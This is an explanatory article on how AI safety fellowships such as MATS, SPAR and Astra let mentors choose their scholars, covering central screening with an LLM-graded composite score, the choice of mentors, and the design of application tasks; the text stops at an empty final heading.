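# How mentors choose their own scholars in AI safety fellowships

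## Fellowships in which mentors choose their scholars

An AI safety fellowship is a research placement, usually of a few months, in which someone fairly new to the field (the scholar, also called a "fellow" or "mentee") works on a project under an experienced researcher (the mentor). In several of these fellowships, each mentor sets a research agenda, often puts their own questions to applicants, and has a say in whom they supervise, so no single committee picks everyone. MATS, the best documented of these programs, compares the process in its *Frequently asked questions* with applying to PhD supervisors.

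MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a full-time program in Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 cohort runs for twelve weeks, from January 19 to April 10, at 40 hours a week. Scholars receive $19,200, free housing and a computing budget, which MATS puts at up to $16,000 a month in technical streams and up to $8,000 in the others. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote. Its three-month projects for spring 2026 typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. Constellation, a Berkeley organization that also provides workspace for AI safety researchers, runs the Astra Fellowship. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Astra scholars work full-time from September 2026 to February 2027 for $8,400 a month.

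Mentors mainly offer time and direction. MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but arrangements vary a good deal across its listed autumn 2026 streams. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy, warns that they will not debug code, and gives the scholar wide latitude in choosing a project. The mentors of a cybersecurity stream assign the project's direction themselves. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most scholars weekly and help them plan and deal with obstacles.

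The scholar does the research, writes a research plan midway through and presents the results at a closing symposium. Scholars can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. They need their mentor's endorsement, and about 80% of applicants get the extension. A mentor who picks a scholar in November may therefore still be supervising that person more than a year later.

MATS sorts its mentors into tracks and streams. A track is a broad research area, and there are seven: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. Inside each track are several streams. A stream is one mentor, or a group of mentors with a shared agenda, that takes its own applications. (Constellation uses "stream" for something closer to a MATS track.)

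Streams differ in the applicants they need. ARC asks for a strong mathematical background, while a stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens needs someone who will contact companies and build prototypes unprompted. Fit is the match between an applicant's skills and what an agenda needs. Mentor taste is a mentor's steady preference for a certain kind of person, for reasons the agenda does not explain. Because of it, two mentors with near-identical agendas may still disagree about an applicant. Noise is inconsistency in a mentor's own judgments, since a mentor who judged the same application again a month later might place it differently. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell which of these led to the rejection.

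### From application form to offer

MATS now combines its own screening with the mentors' choices. For the winter 2027 cycle, applications opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. In Stage 1, applicants fill in a general form, where they choose one or more tracks, describe their background, write two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, and name two referees. Some tracks add one to three questions. Stage 1 also includes a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of this unless a particular form or test allows it.

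Most central review, meaning screening by program staff or by a common rubric before mentors see an application, happens in Stage 2, in September. Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two standardized assessments of research taste (roughly, judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing) and of technical implementation. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who do well enough then choose streams. Applicants who passed Stage 1 in the other six tracks skip the assessments and go straight to choosing streams.

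Applicants answer questions for each stream they choose. Most streams require short responses, and some require a longer research proposal. Applicants can apply to any number of MATS streams, and MATS asks them to rank their choices. It also sends a form with its own questions to the referees of selected candidates.

Mentors run Stage 3, from October to early November. They read the applications to their streams, often set a work test or hold an interview, and then rank the applicants they would take. A ranked applicant does not yet have an offer. A final matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own, so that each successful applicant receives a single offer in early to mid-November.

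*My MATS 11.0 application experience* gives a successful applicant's rough account of the hours spent applying to the autumn 2026 cohort, which had much the same stages. The general form took about 2 hours and the tests about 4. The applicant then applied to nine streams, which took 20 to 25 hours and involved answering 14 questions with some 4,500 words in total. Preparing for a single 25-minute interview took another 10 hours. The OpenAI safety team's stream accepted the applicant, and the other eight streams rejected them. This is one person's experience, and the applicant thought afterwards that nine streams had been too many, but more than half of the work went into questions set by individual streams and only a small part into anything the program graded centrally.

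### Who makes the decision

SPAR gives mentors the most control over selection. SPAR's *Advice for applying* states that mentors, not the SPAR team, choose whom to shortlist, using their own criteria. Mentors assess each project application separately, so a person who applies to six projects gets six decisions.

In an ordinary MATS stream, the mentor chooses the scholars too, but only from applicants who have passed central review. MATS also decides who gets to be a mentor. In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd describe this step as part of a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors and mentors select scholars. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, while MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisors rated the mentor applicants. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 out of 10 or more, and took some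 from between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Before mentors chose their scholars, MATS set how many each could take.

In a pooled stream, several mentors share one application, and scholars get their mentors after admission. The largest example was the "megastream" of MATS's Summer 2026 program, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects to the new scholars. The autumn 2026 version is called the Anthropic Stream. Scholars have about a week to try projects before they state their preferences. From the second week, each scholar has a project, and the person who pitched it is the primary mentor. ARC also pairs scholars with mentors after admitting them, though on a much smaller scale.

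It is unclear whether Astra's mentors have as much control over selection as SPAR's, because Constellation does not say in either of its calls for applications who makes the final admission decision. Applicants to the empirical stream go through the same stages: an initial screening, a coding test with a reference check, work tests and an interview. Constellation pairs scholars with mentors at the start of the program, when host organizations pitch their projects. Mentors have an earlier role in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, where the second stage is screening specific to a mentor, such as a work test or a request for writing samples. A few scholars in that stream do independent research instead of joining a mentor's agenda.

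| Arrangement | First screening | Who picks the scholar | When the scholar gets a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR project | The project's mentor | The mentor | On acceptance |
| MATS, ordinary stream (winter 2027) | MATS, centrally | Mentors rank, then a match uses both sides' rankings | With the offer |
| MATS, pooled Anthropic Stream (autumn 2026) | MATS, centrally | The stream, from one shared application | From week 2 of the program |
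| Astra, empirical | Common stages | Not stated | At the start of the program |
| Astra, strategy and governance | Initial screening, then mentor-specific screening | Not stated | Not stated; a few work independently |

The programs also differ in size and selectivity. MATS reported having 98 scholars in summer 2025 and planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in summer 2026. As of October 2026, it puts its acceptance rate at about 4 to 7%. SPAR is larger and accepts a higher share of applicants. It listed more than 80 projects for fall 2025, when it expected to take over 200 people, and had more than 130 projects by spring 2026. Its acceptance rate in fall 2025 ranged from 13% for people who applied to one or two projects to 33% for those who applied to six to ten. The number of applications per project also varied widely that season, with one project receiving 249 and another five.

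### How the procedure changed

MATS was designed almost from the beginning to let mentors choose their scholars. In 2022 the program, then called SERI MATS after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, announced six mentors for its second round. The organizers asked each mentor for a set of questions that would be enough to select candidates the mentor would be happy to take. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to complete the question set for each one.

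Admission in 2022 was also provisional. Scholars first spent four weeks reading, at about ten hours a week, and then did a two-week "research sprint" with a mentor to test fit. They entered the eight-week program only if the sprint went well. A commenter on the announcement objected that this would put off cautious applicants who could not risk losing their summer plans, and suggested several shorter sprints with different mentors, like the rotations in some PhD programs. Today's pooled streams partly resemble this suggestion, but their trial week comes after admission and determines which project a scholar works on, not whether they get a place.

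As the number of mentors grew, selection became dozens of small, parallel selections. The summer 2024 cohort had 40 mentors to apply to. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve of them and acceptances from five, which was unusual even then. The rules were still much the same in July 2025, when MATS was preparing the winter 2026 cohort. Everyone submitted a common pre-application and at least one stream application. Mentors judged people mainly on the application to their own stream, although they could see applicants' submissions to other streams, and each stream decided whether to add a coding screen or an interview. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for that cohort add that the pre-application and stream applications were reviewed at the same time, so applicants did not have to pass the pre-application first. In the past, applicants whom several mentors wanted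 had been able to choose between them.

MATS began screening applicants centrally with the summer 2026 cohort. On its website, MATS confirmed the general change by telling autumn 2026 applicants that a "centralized review period" would come before any evaluations by streams. The details come from a less official source.

### The May 2026 analysis of MATS's data

*MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) is an unsigned set of 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of how MATS picked its scholars. Its stated purpose was to help design selection for autumn 2026. By its own account, it draws on five cohorts, numbered 6.0 to 10.0 (summer 2024 to summer 2026), and combines application records with mentors' evaluations of their scholars, reviews made during the program, alumni publications and an alumni survey. The data include 2,203 applicants from the last cohort, with duplicates removed.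 No other public source describes this kind of selection in comparable detail.

One of its pages, *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, dates the changes. In cohorts 7.0 (winter 2024–25) and 8.0 (summer 2025), the streams did all the review. Cohort 9.0 (winter 2026) also had a partial central review. In cohort 10.0 (summer 2026), applicants entered through central review.

For the Empirical track that review came down to a composite score, a single number from 0 to 4 by which MATS ordered applicants. Language models did the grading, against written rubrics. (MATS was at the same time forbidding applicants to write with them.) *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula:

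composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 50% on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience bears directly on the streams in question, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. An applicant with a 3 on every attribute would score 3.0 with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience. The central score therefore includes a crude measure of fit before any mentor looks at the applicant.

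A language model also gave each applicant a recommendation for each stream, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". According to *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, these recommendations were advisory and streams made their own decisions. Applicants could also advance despite a low score. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 14 people who advanced because of a top result in CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, and 133 who advanced because of the stream recommendations. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda ran his own selection in parallel.

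*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the first screen and 804 reached the streams. Streams engaged with 519 of those, for instance through a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. In total, 1,399 people left the process before the mentors' stage and 615 during it. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted an offer.

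It is unclear how far to trust this analysis. It is not on MATS's own domain, has no named author and has not been peer reviewed, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. It looks like an internal working document, because its methods notes discuss anonymized source files, a bug in a form and a rule from "project memory". One note cites a file called CLAUDE.md, the name of the instruction file that Anthropic's coding assistant reads, so a language model probably did at least some of the work. However, the figures agree with what MATS has published. The 5.7% offer rate falls within MATS's stated range, and 126 offers is about right for a planned cohort of 120. The data are therefore probably real, but this agreement doesn't show that the individual analyses are correct.

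The text and the tables also disagree in places. The commentary in *B1* puts the share of applicants reaching the streams who were ranked at about 30%, but 189 out of 804 is 24%. The commentary in *A1* states that the lowest-scoring 60% of Empirical applicants essentially never reached the streams, but its table shows that between 16% and 31% of them did, depending on the score band, though almost none were ranked. *C4* describes the share of scholars with high ratings from mentors as about 25 to 35% in every cohort, but its table has a range of 22% to 40%. *A4* gives the cutoff for the composite score as 0.00 but places a group with an average of 2.12 below it.

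Other mismatches probably come from differences in definition. The analysis repeatedly gives the number who advanced as about 600, far from 804 but close to the 638 that *B1* has for the Empirical track alone. *A1* has 791 Empirical applicants at the same stage, because it counts everyone with a stream application on file rather than everyone whose record shows that stage as the furthest reached. The same difference may explain why *B2* has 1,059 people at the mentors' stage. Where the commentary and a table conflict, the table is the safer guide, and any percentage of "Stage 3 applicants" depends on which count is the denominator.

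For summer 2026, the first centrally screened cohort, the analysis can compare the composite score with what mentors wanted, but not with how the scholars they chose turned out. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains that the main outcome for this cohort is whether at least one stream ranked an applicant. The cohort had only just been chosen, so mentors had not yet evaluated anyone in it. Their evaluations all come from cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, before the composite score became the gate.

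## Deciding how much of the choice to leave to mentors

A program has to decide how much of the selection its mentors will do before it writes questions or opens applications. SPAR leaves nearly all of the selection to its mentors. MATS did much the same until summer 2025, but in summer 2026 more than half of its applicants left the process before any mentor had read their applications.

### Why let mentors choose

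MATS has long considered mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their research. According to a review of the winter 2023–24 cohort by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, this is the main reason MATS picks its mentors first and then looks for scholars who meet their specifications. The review also gives a more practical reason, which is that funders' enthusiasm for the mentors partly determined how many scholars MATS could afford.

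Mentors sometimes misjudge their own needs. In that cohort, one mentor turned down two applicants, one with a perfect score on a coding test and one with a near-perfect score, and later said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience. Program staff probably couldn't have prevented this, since they would have needed to understand the mentor's project better than the mentor did.

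A mentor who chooses badly also loses time every week for months, much more than a program officer would lose by making the same mistake. Of the mentors whom Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said that time spent on an additional scholar would be taken from their own projects.

The same incentive may make mentors too cautious. MATS's stated policy was that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Yet it also expected most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, who can look risky in an application. A mentor with two places may not take any such risks, even though a program with 60 could take several. To counter this, the program could fund an extra place for a less certain candidate if the mentor is willing to spend the time.

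Leaving the choice to mentors also spreads the risk of error. A mistake in a common rubric affects every scholar in the cohort, whereas a mistake by one mentor affects two or three. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS has never had a uniform selection process, so it can compare the results of different ones. He also wants part of the program's research to consist of long shots, perhaps twenty of them, that together make up a large share of the whole. However, most of this variety comes from admitting mentors with different agendas, and MATS could keep it while choosing scholars centrally. Letting mentors choose adds more variety only if they look for different things in applicants.

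Favoritism is a more awkward problem, because the field is small and mentors know some of their applicants. One winter 2023–24 mentor told MATS about such a conflict of interest, and MATS asked for a more rigorous process. The mentor scored every applicant in a spreadsheet and later thought this had taken a lot of time for little benefit. Central review can require a mentor's friend to meet the same minimum as everyone else, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the mentor still makes the final choice.

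### Why review applications centrally

The most obvious reason not to leave the whole choice to mentors is the amount of reading. In summer 2026, the most popular stream listed in MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* had 396 applicants and ranked only five of them. Reading all the applications would take its mentor 33 hours at five minutes each, or 66 hours at ten. If the mentor took all five and met each of them for an hour a week over a twelve-week program, the meetings would take 60 hours, less than the reading would take at ten minutes per application.

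Those 396 people had already passed central review. If all MATS applicants had gone on to apply to streams in the same proportions, the stream would have had about 820 applicants, and reading their applications would have taken 137 hours.

Mentors duplicate much of each other's work. 1,059 people made 9,143 applications to 46 streams, or between eight and nine per person. At ten minutes per application, mentors would need about 1,500 hours to read them all, while a single reader who looked at each person once would need under 180. Some of the extra reading is useful, because judging an answer about a particular agenda requires knowing that agenda. But a person's background and coding ability are the same in every application, so someone can assess them once for all the streams.

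Central review can also set a common minimum standard. MATS tried this on a small scale in winter 2023–24, when it paid CodeSignal to give coding tests to applicants to empirical streams. MATS could only afford to test 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take the test, which used up most of the time the screening was meant to save. A minimum that suits every stream is also hard to find. A coding test may make sense for a stream that runs experiments on language models, but it would exclude good applicants from a stream that needs proofs.

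The other benefit of a shared assessment is that it makes applicants comparable across streams. If every mentor sets a different task, nobody can tell whether someone rejected by one stream was stronger than someone accepted by another. Mentors' acceptance rates in winter 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and one mentor asked for better coordination across streams. A shared assessment also lets staff check later whether it was useful.

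Mentors don't behave as if there were one correct order of applicants, though a shared score can also give that impression. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a stream's own ranking and the central score ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, although most streams had ranked ten people or fewer. This is a reason to give mentors the shared information but be careful about using it to decide for them.

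### The summer 2026 gate

MATS used a composite score to make decisions in summer 2026, at least in the Empirical track. Some of the weights look strange once multiplied out. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, which counted for 35% of the composite, so an extra grade in mathematics added 0.07 points, compared with 0.15 for an extra grade in soft skills.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts the number of Empirical applicants at 1,683, of whom the first screen removed only 91. The composite therefore did nearly all of the excluding. The table below divides the applicants into fifths by composite score. The counts come from multiplying out the percentages in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

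| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

Almost everyone in the highest fifth advanced. For applicants below that, the gate was less strict than its description suggests, partly because MATS made exceptions and probably also because people could apply to several tracks and enter through another one.

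The analysis of MATS's data uses the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the composite predicted mentors' choices. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not rank, with a tie counting as half. It would be 0.5 if the score were unrelated to mentors' choices, and 1 if every ranked applicant scored higher than every unranked one.

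The AUC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.789 to 0.855) across all 1,683 Empirical applicants and 0.68 (0.631 to 0.724) among the 791 who reached mentors.

The first figure is inflated because the gate helped to produce the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. It kept 892 people away from mentors, mostly people with low scores, and mentors could not rank applicants they never saw. All 892 still count as "not ranked" in the calculation, where they make up 58% of the unranked group. The published figures imply that a ranked applicant had a higher score than one of these people about 93% of the time, but had a higher score than an unranked person who did reach mentors only 68% of the time. The overall AUC is a weighted average:

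0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.68 ≈ 0.82

The higher estimate would be fair only if mentors would have turned down all 892. The figure of 0.68 is probably a little low, since the gate had already removed many weak applicants about whom the composite and the mentors would have agreed. The real agreement is likely between the two. The AUC measures only agreement with mentors, not whether the score or the mentors picked the people who would do the best research.

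Different weights would not have helped much. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that fitting the weights to mentors' rankings raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, well within the margin of error. Surprisingly, the fitted weight for machine-learning engineering, which made up half of the technical component, fell to the lowest value allowed, because once the other attributes were taken into account, mentors were no more likely to rank applicants with higher engineering grades.

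### Whom the gate lost

Applicants who got past the gate on other grounds give some idea of whom it excluded. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that streams ranked 5 of the 14 applicants advanced for a top coding score (36%) and none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composite scores. This comparison makes the coding group look better than it should, because that group's average composite was 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached mentors, while the 14 regular entrants averaged 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 4. People with scores that low had probably come in through a different track.

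A fairer comparison for the coding group is all Empirical applicants who reached mentors. Streams ranked 36% of the coding group and 19% of all these applicants, but the coding group had only 14 people, so the confidence interval for its rate runs from 16% to 61%. In the May 2026 analysis of MATS's data, coding scores also predict who gets in but not how mentors later rate them.

Another 14 applicants had failed the gate but had trained with Neel Nanda. Streams ranked 8 of them (57%), mostly through Nanda's separate process. Nanda uses a training period to choose his scholars, and in winter 2023–24 he took 30 people into it and kept 10. So he had probably seen these 14 applicants at work, which a grader of written applications can't do. MATS concludes in its commentary that the composite was correct to put them below the bar, but this is circular because the bar was the composite itself.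 Nanda's choices don't prove that the gate was wrong, because he had already picked these people for training and was partly confirming his own earlier judgment.

MATS let 118 others through to mentors because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and streams ranked 13 of them (11%). Mentors couldn't rank rejected applicants, so it is meaningless to treat the 11% as an improvement on the 0% of rejected applicants who were ranked, as the commentary does. The 11% is below the 19% for everyone who reached mentors, but mentors still wanted about one in nine of these people.

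These groups are too small, and MATS chose them too selectively, to show how many good applicants the gate lost. If mentors had ranked the 892 excluded people at the same rates as people with similar scores who reached them, they would have ranked about 80 of them. The true number is probably lower, because people who got through with a low score usually had something else in their favor. Still, the groups suggest that a gate like this tends to miss people with one outstanding skill, because averaging dilutes it, and people who suit one stream very well, because a common rubric undervalues that fit. The rubric also leaves out whatever a mentor has learned from working with an applicant.

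The language model's recommendations were a poor substitute for mentors' judgment and gave mentors almost no help in deciding which applications to read. They favored advancing the applicant in 251 of the 257 cases where a stream later ranked that person, but also in 8,340 of all 9,143 cases. Streams ranked the applicant in 3.0% of the cases where the recommendation was favorable, compared with 2.8% of all cases.

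How strict a gate should be depends on what mentors' time is worth. Mentors ranked 22 of the 260 people who reached them from the lowest three-fifths by composite score. If those people applied to as many streams as everyone else and mentors spent ten minutes on each application, mentors read for about 17 hours for every person they ranked, compared with 5 hours in the highest fifth. MATS's analysis recommends a hard floor at around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach mentors, because streams almost never rank anyone from the lowest tenths. But a floor at the 33rd percentile would have removed the same 22 people, or 15% of everyone mentors ranked in the Empirical track. A floor with exceptions seems easier to defend, particularly if a mentor can ask to see a named applicant who fell below it.

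For winter 2027, MATS is giving Empirical applicants standardized assessments. This makes screening depend more on the work they do, so it should reject fewer people who are better than their résumés suggest.

### Which mentors to admit, and how many places to give them

A program that lets mentors choose their scholars has already made a larger decision by choosing the mentors. In winter 2023–24, more than half of the scholars' final presentations at MATS featured interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), and Rocket and colleagues announced that MATS would move away from this concentration. MATS did so through its choice of mentors, so it didn't need to judge scholars' applications differently. The next winter, it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, and relatively many of those who worked on evaluations or on the oversight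 and control of AI systems.

Until then, MATS's executives had picked mentors themselves. They considered how much a mentor's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much mentoring experience the mentor had. They also considered what the mentor would do without MATS, because a professor with plenty of PhD students gains less from the program than someone with no other source of help.

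For winter 2024–25, prospective mentors asked for nearly three times as many scholars as MATS expected to take, and MATS left much of this judgment to outside advisors. It listed roughly 100 possible advisors and invited 30, of whom 12 took part. Most rated only the prospective mentors whose research they knew well, and the median prospective mentor received four ratings. The advisors also recommended how many scholars each mentor should supervise.

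How many places a mentor gets matters as much as whether the mentor is admitted, because a mentor with one place and a mentor with five face different choices. In winter 2023–24 MATS could not afford all the scholars its mentors wanted, so it allocated places by the value of one more scholar to each mentor. An experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a novice got a first, but perhaps not an eighth. A year later, MATS allocated places largely by the advisors' ratings and by feedback on returning mentors from their past scholars and MATS's research managers. The typical scholar in that cohort shared a mentor with two others.

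Competition among mentors has grown since. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of them for winter 2026. Kidd told Haimes about an even larger round, apparently the one for summer 2026, in which 275 people applied and MATS rejected about 80%. Thirty advisors rated the applicants, and MATS used those ratings alone to accept roughly the top 10% and reject roughly the bottom 40%. Among the rest, it chose returning mentors based on how their scholars and MATS staff had rated them. For new mentors, it first picked agendas it thought deserved a boost, then filled the remaining places on merit.

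Deferring to advisors raises the question of whether the advisors can be trusted. One critic complained that outsiders couldn't check MATS's judgment from its summary statistics about the advisors, and asked for names. MATS had kept the names private so that advisors would be honest about their colleagues, but later published some of them. Haimes raised the concern that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funders. Kidd denied it, and said that the main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), trusts MATS's process and isn't consulted on mentors. But he had just explained that he built the advisory committee from the experts that funder would itself consult. The funder may not need to intervene if the same people are advising both organizations.

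### The dispute over what mentors select for

In late 2025, Kidd wrote that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, was astonished. He thought the median scholar had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of a program half the scholars could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He wrote that recent scholars might be better machine-learning researchers than the early ones, but were worse contributors to the field.

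Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved consistently, and that in his experience the claim about half the scholars was wrong. He also said that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. This did not reassure Habryka, who worried that people learn to optimize for whatever a desirable program measures, and that more competition makes this worse.

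Habryka guessed that mentors' ratings were rising because more of the mentors wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct, and he considered it good that more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research. They disagreed about whether a program should accept mentors' preferences as the standard.

Kidd thought that it should, or at least that Habryka was asking for skills that most highly rated mentors didn't put first. He added that even the technical mentors Habryka admired mostly looked for research ability and expected people to learn strategy on the job. Another participant argued that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field is short of people who can execute them. Someone else objected that the field has very few ideas likely to solve the alignment problem, so more execution would not help much.

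Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy on the job, but he was much less willing to recruit people who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also doubted that good researchers necessarily know what matters most for the field. He thought that large organizations with many vacancies push a training program toward supplying staff rather than future leaders.

Neither of them had much evidence. Kidd said at the time that he had no plots ready, and Habryka was relying on his own conversations with scholars. In the May 2026 analysis of MATS's data, average mentor ratings were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026. This counts against a steady rise in those years, but it doesn't support Habryka either, because if mentors mainly want execution, their ratings would not fall when scholars' strategic understanding declined. A scholar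 who had attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts partly agreed with Habryka. The scholar had met people in 2025 who had hardly thought about existential risk, but found that most were very concerned about it. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the earlier cohort had included more very weak people.

One participant first said that MATS should defer almost completely to mentors, then partly changed their mind. They concluded that mentors should have a large say but are likely to pick whoever will get the current project done, so MATS may want to balance that by looking for people who will be valuable in the long run. This weakens the argument that mentors choose well because they bear the consequences of bad choices. A mentor is worse off if a scholar can't do the project, but not if the scholar does it well and then leaves to make AI systems more powerful.

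A program could respond by centrally testing whether applicants understand the arguments about AI risk. One former scholar proposed closed-book questions, without internet access or a language model, though others expected applicants to prepare for them easily. The program could also admit more mentors who value such understanding. One MATS mentor wrote during the dispute that they had deliberately chosen scholars who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program without feeling pressure to produce anything. Mentors who choose their own scholars can do this without anyone else's agreement, but mentors who want such scholars seem to be rare. An applicant with no technical background replied that finding one had been incredibly difficult.

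## Writing a mentor's questions and tasks

Mentors who choose their own scholars learn about them mostly from the questions and tasks they set. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues defend making these hard. They argue that hard tasks make mentors' assessments less noisy and help separate the best applicants from the good ones, and that this is worth losing some promising people who decide not to apply. They add, based on what past applicants and scholars told them, that applicants often find the problems fun and useful practice. People who gave up halfway probably enjoyed them less.

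Application requirements vary a lot between MATS streams. In the first batch of 18 mentors for summer 2024, ten set written questions and eight set none. Because of this variation, MATS told winter 2026 applicants that they might still be under consideration even if nobody had invited them to an interview.

### Short answers and research proposals

A short written answer is the least demanding task a mentor can set, but it takes applicants longer than its length suggests. MATS's guidance for autumn 2026 was that a strong response takes 45 to 90 minutes, and *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports a time closer to two hours. If 200 applicants (an assumed number) each spend 90 minutes on one question, they spend 300 hours in total.

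Some mentors only ask what experience an applicant has in research or machine learning. The answers mostly repeat the résumé, but they show whether the applicant can explain a project briefly.

Conceptual questions can show how applicants approach unsolved problems. In winter 2022, Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar required applicants to attempt either a group of three problems or a single one that began "Solve alignment given these relaxations". Relaxations are simplifying assumptions, so the single problem was an easier version of one that nobody has solved. It tested whether applicants could make progress without a known method and notice where their own proposals failed, but not whether they could run an experiment.

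By autumn 2026, the most common kind of stream question asked applicants to discuss a research direction that interested them. This tests research taste and whether an idea is specific enough to carry out. The applicant mentioned above told OpenAI's safety team which models they would use, how they would evaluate them and how intermediate results would change their thinking, and believed this answer was the main reason they got an interview. However, a proposal doesn't show whether the applicant could finish the project. The idea may also not be their own, since papers often list follow-ups and a language model can suggest more.

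A mentor can partly check whether an idea is the applicant's own by discussing it with them. In OpenAI's interview, the applicant first gave a presentation on a paper they had received the day before. The interviewer then brought up the applicant's written answer. This caught the applicant slightly off guard, even though they had put a lot of work into the answer, so some hesitation is weak evidence that a person didn't write their own proposal.

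Mentors who need scholars with two skills should be careful about testing them separately. On MATS's website, the mentor of a summer 2026 agent foundations stream (theoretical work on when people can justifiably trust AI systems) told applicants that fit was roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A mentor who averaged the marks from one philosophy question and one mathematics question would rate someone with a 4 and a 1 the same as someone with 2.5 in both, although the products are 4 and 6.25. It might be better to give applicants an informal claim about trust and ask them to state a theorem that would support it, because a good answer needs both skills.

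### Coding tests and take-home tasks

A coding test takes a few hours and shows whether someone can write working code under time pressure. The CodeSignal test that MATS used in winter 2023–24 covered general programming, not machine learning. According to Rocket and colleagues, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. But high scores don't predict good mentor ratings later, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports the same result for three cohorts. This suggests that a mentor shouldn't prefer one competent programmer to another because of a slightly higher score. It doesn't show that coding is unimportant, because selection had already removed many weak programmers.

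A coding test can also resemble the research more closely. In the autumn 2026 test for MATS's Empirical track, applicants had to write evaluations of text from language models, with an AI assistant provided. The applicant to OpenAI's stream found the instructions confusing, scored 435 out of 600 and still got in. A score like that may partly reflect how quickly someone understands the instructions.

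Tests of execution suit some mentors better than others. Arthur Conmy, who leads an applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells applicants that he can steer a scholar's project more easily than he can teach someone from scratch to execute fast. He therefore has good reason to test speed. A mentor who plans to leave scholars alone for a week at a time has more reason to test how they choose what to do next.

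A take-home task is a larger piece of work that applicants do unsupervised. MATS's summer 2026 megastream, the large pooled stream, used a five-hour task in research engineering. A task like this can show whether someone can get an experiment running and deal with errors. Because the mentor sets the problem, it gives little evidence of whether the applicant would have picked a good one. Five hours is also too short to show how they handle a project that has been failing for two weeks.

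MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the megastream reviewed about 600 applicants and sent the task to between 80 and 112 of them. Eighty-seven people completed it, and six received offers. Those six scored 31.8 on average, against 22.2 for the 80 people whom the stream rejected after the task, so the scores probably had a large influence on who received offers. The task also gave the stream new information, since MATS's composite score barely predicted how applicants would do on it.

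If everyone used the full five hours, the 87 people spent 435 hours on the task, or 73 hours per offer. If the megastream had given the task to all 600 people it reviewed, applicants would have spent 500 hours per offer. The first review therefore saved applicants a great deal of work, but it also prevented people with unimpressive applications from making up for them in the task.

### Neel Nanda's research task and paid trial

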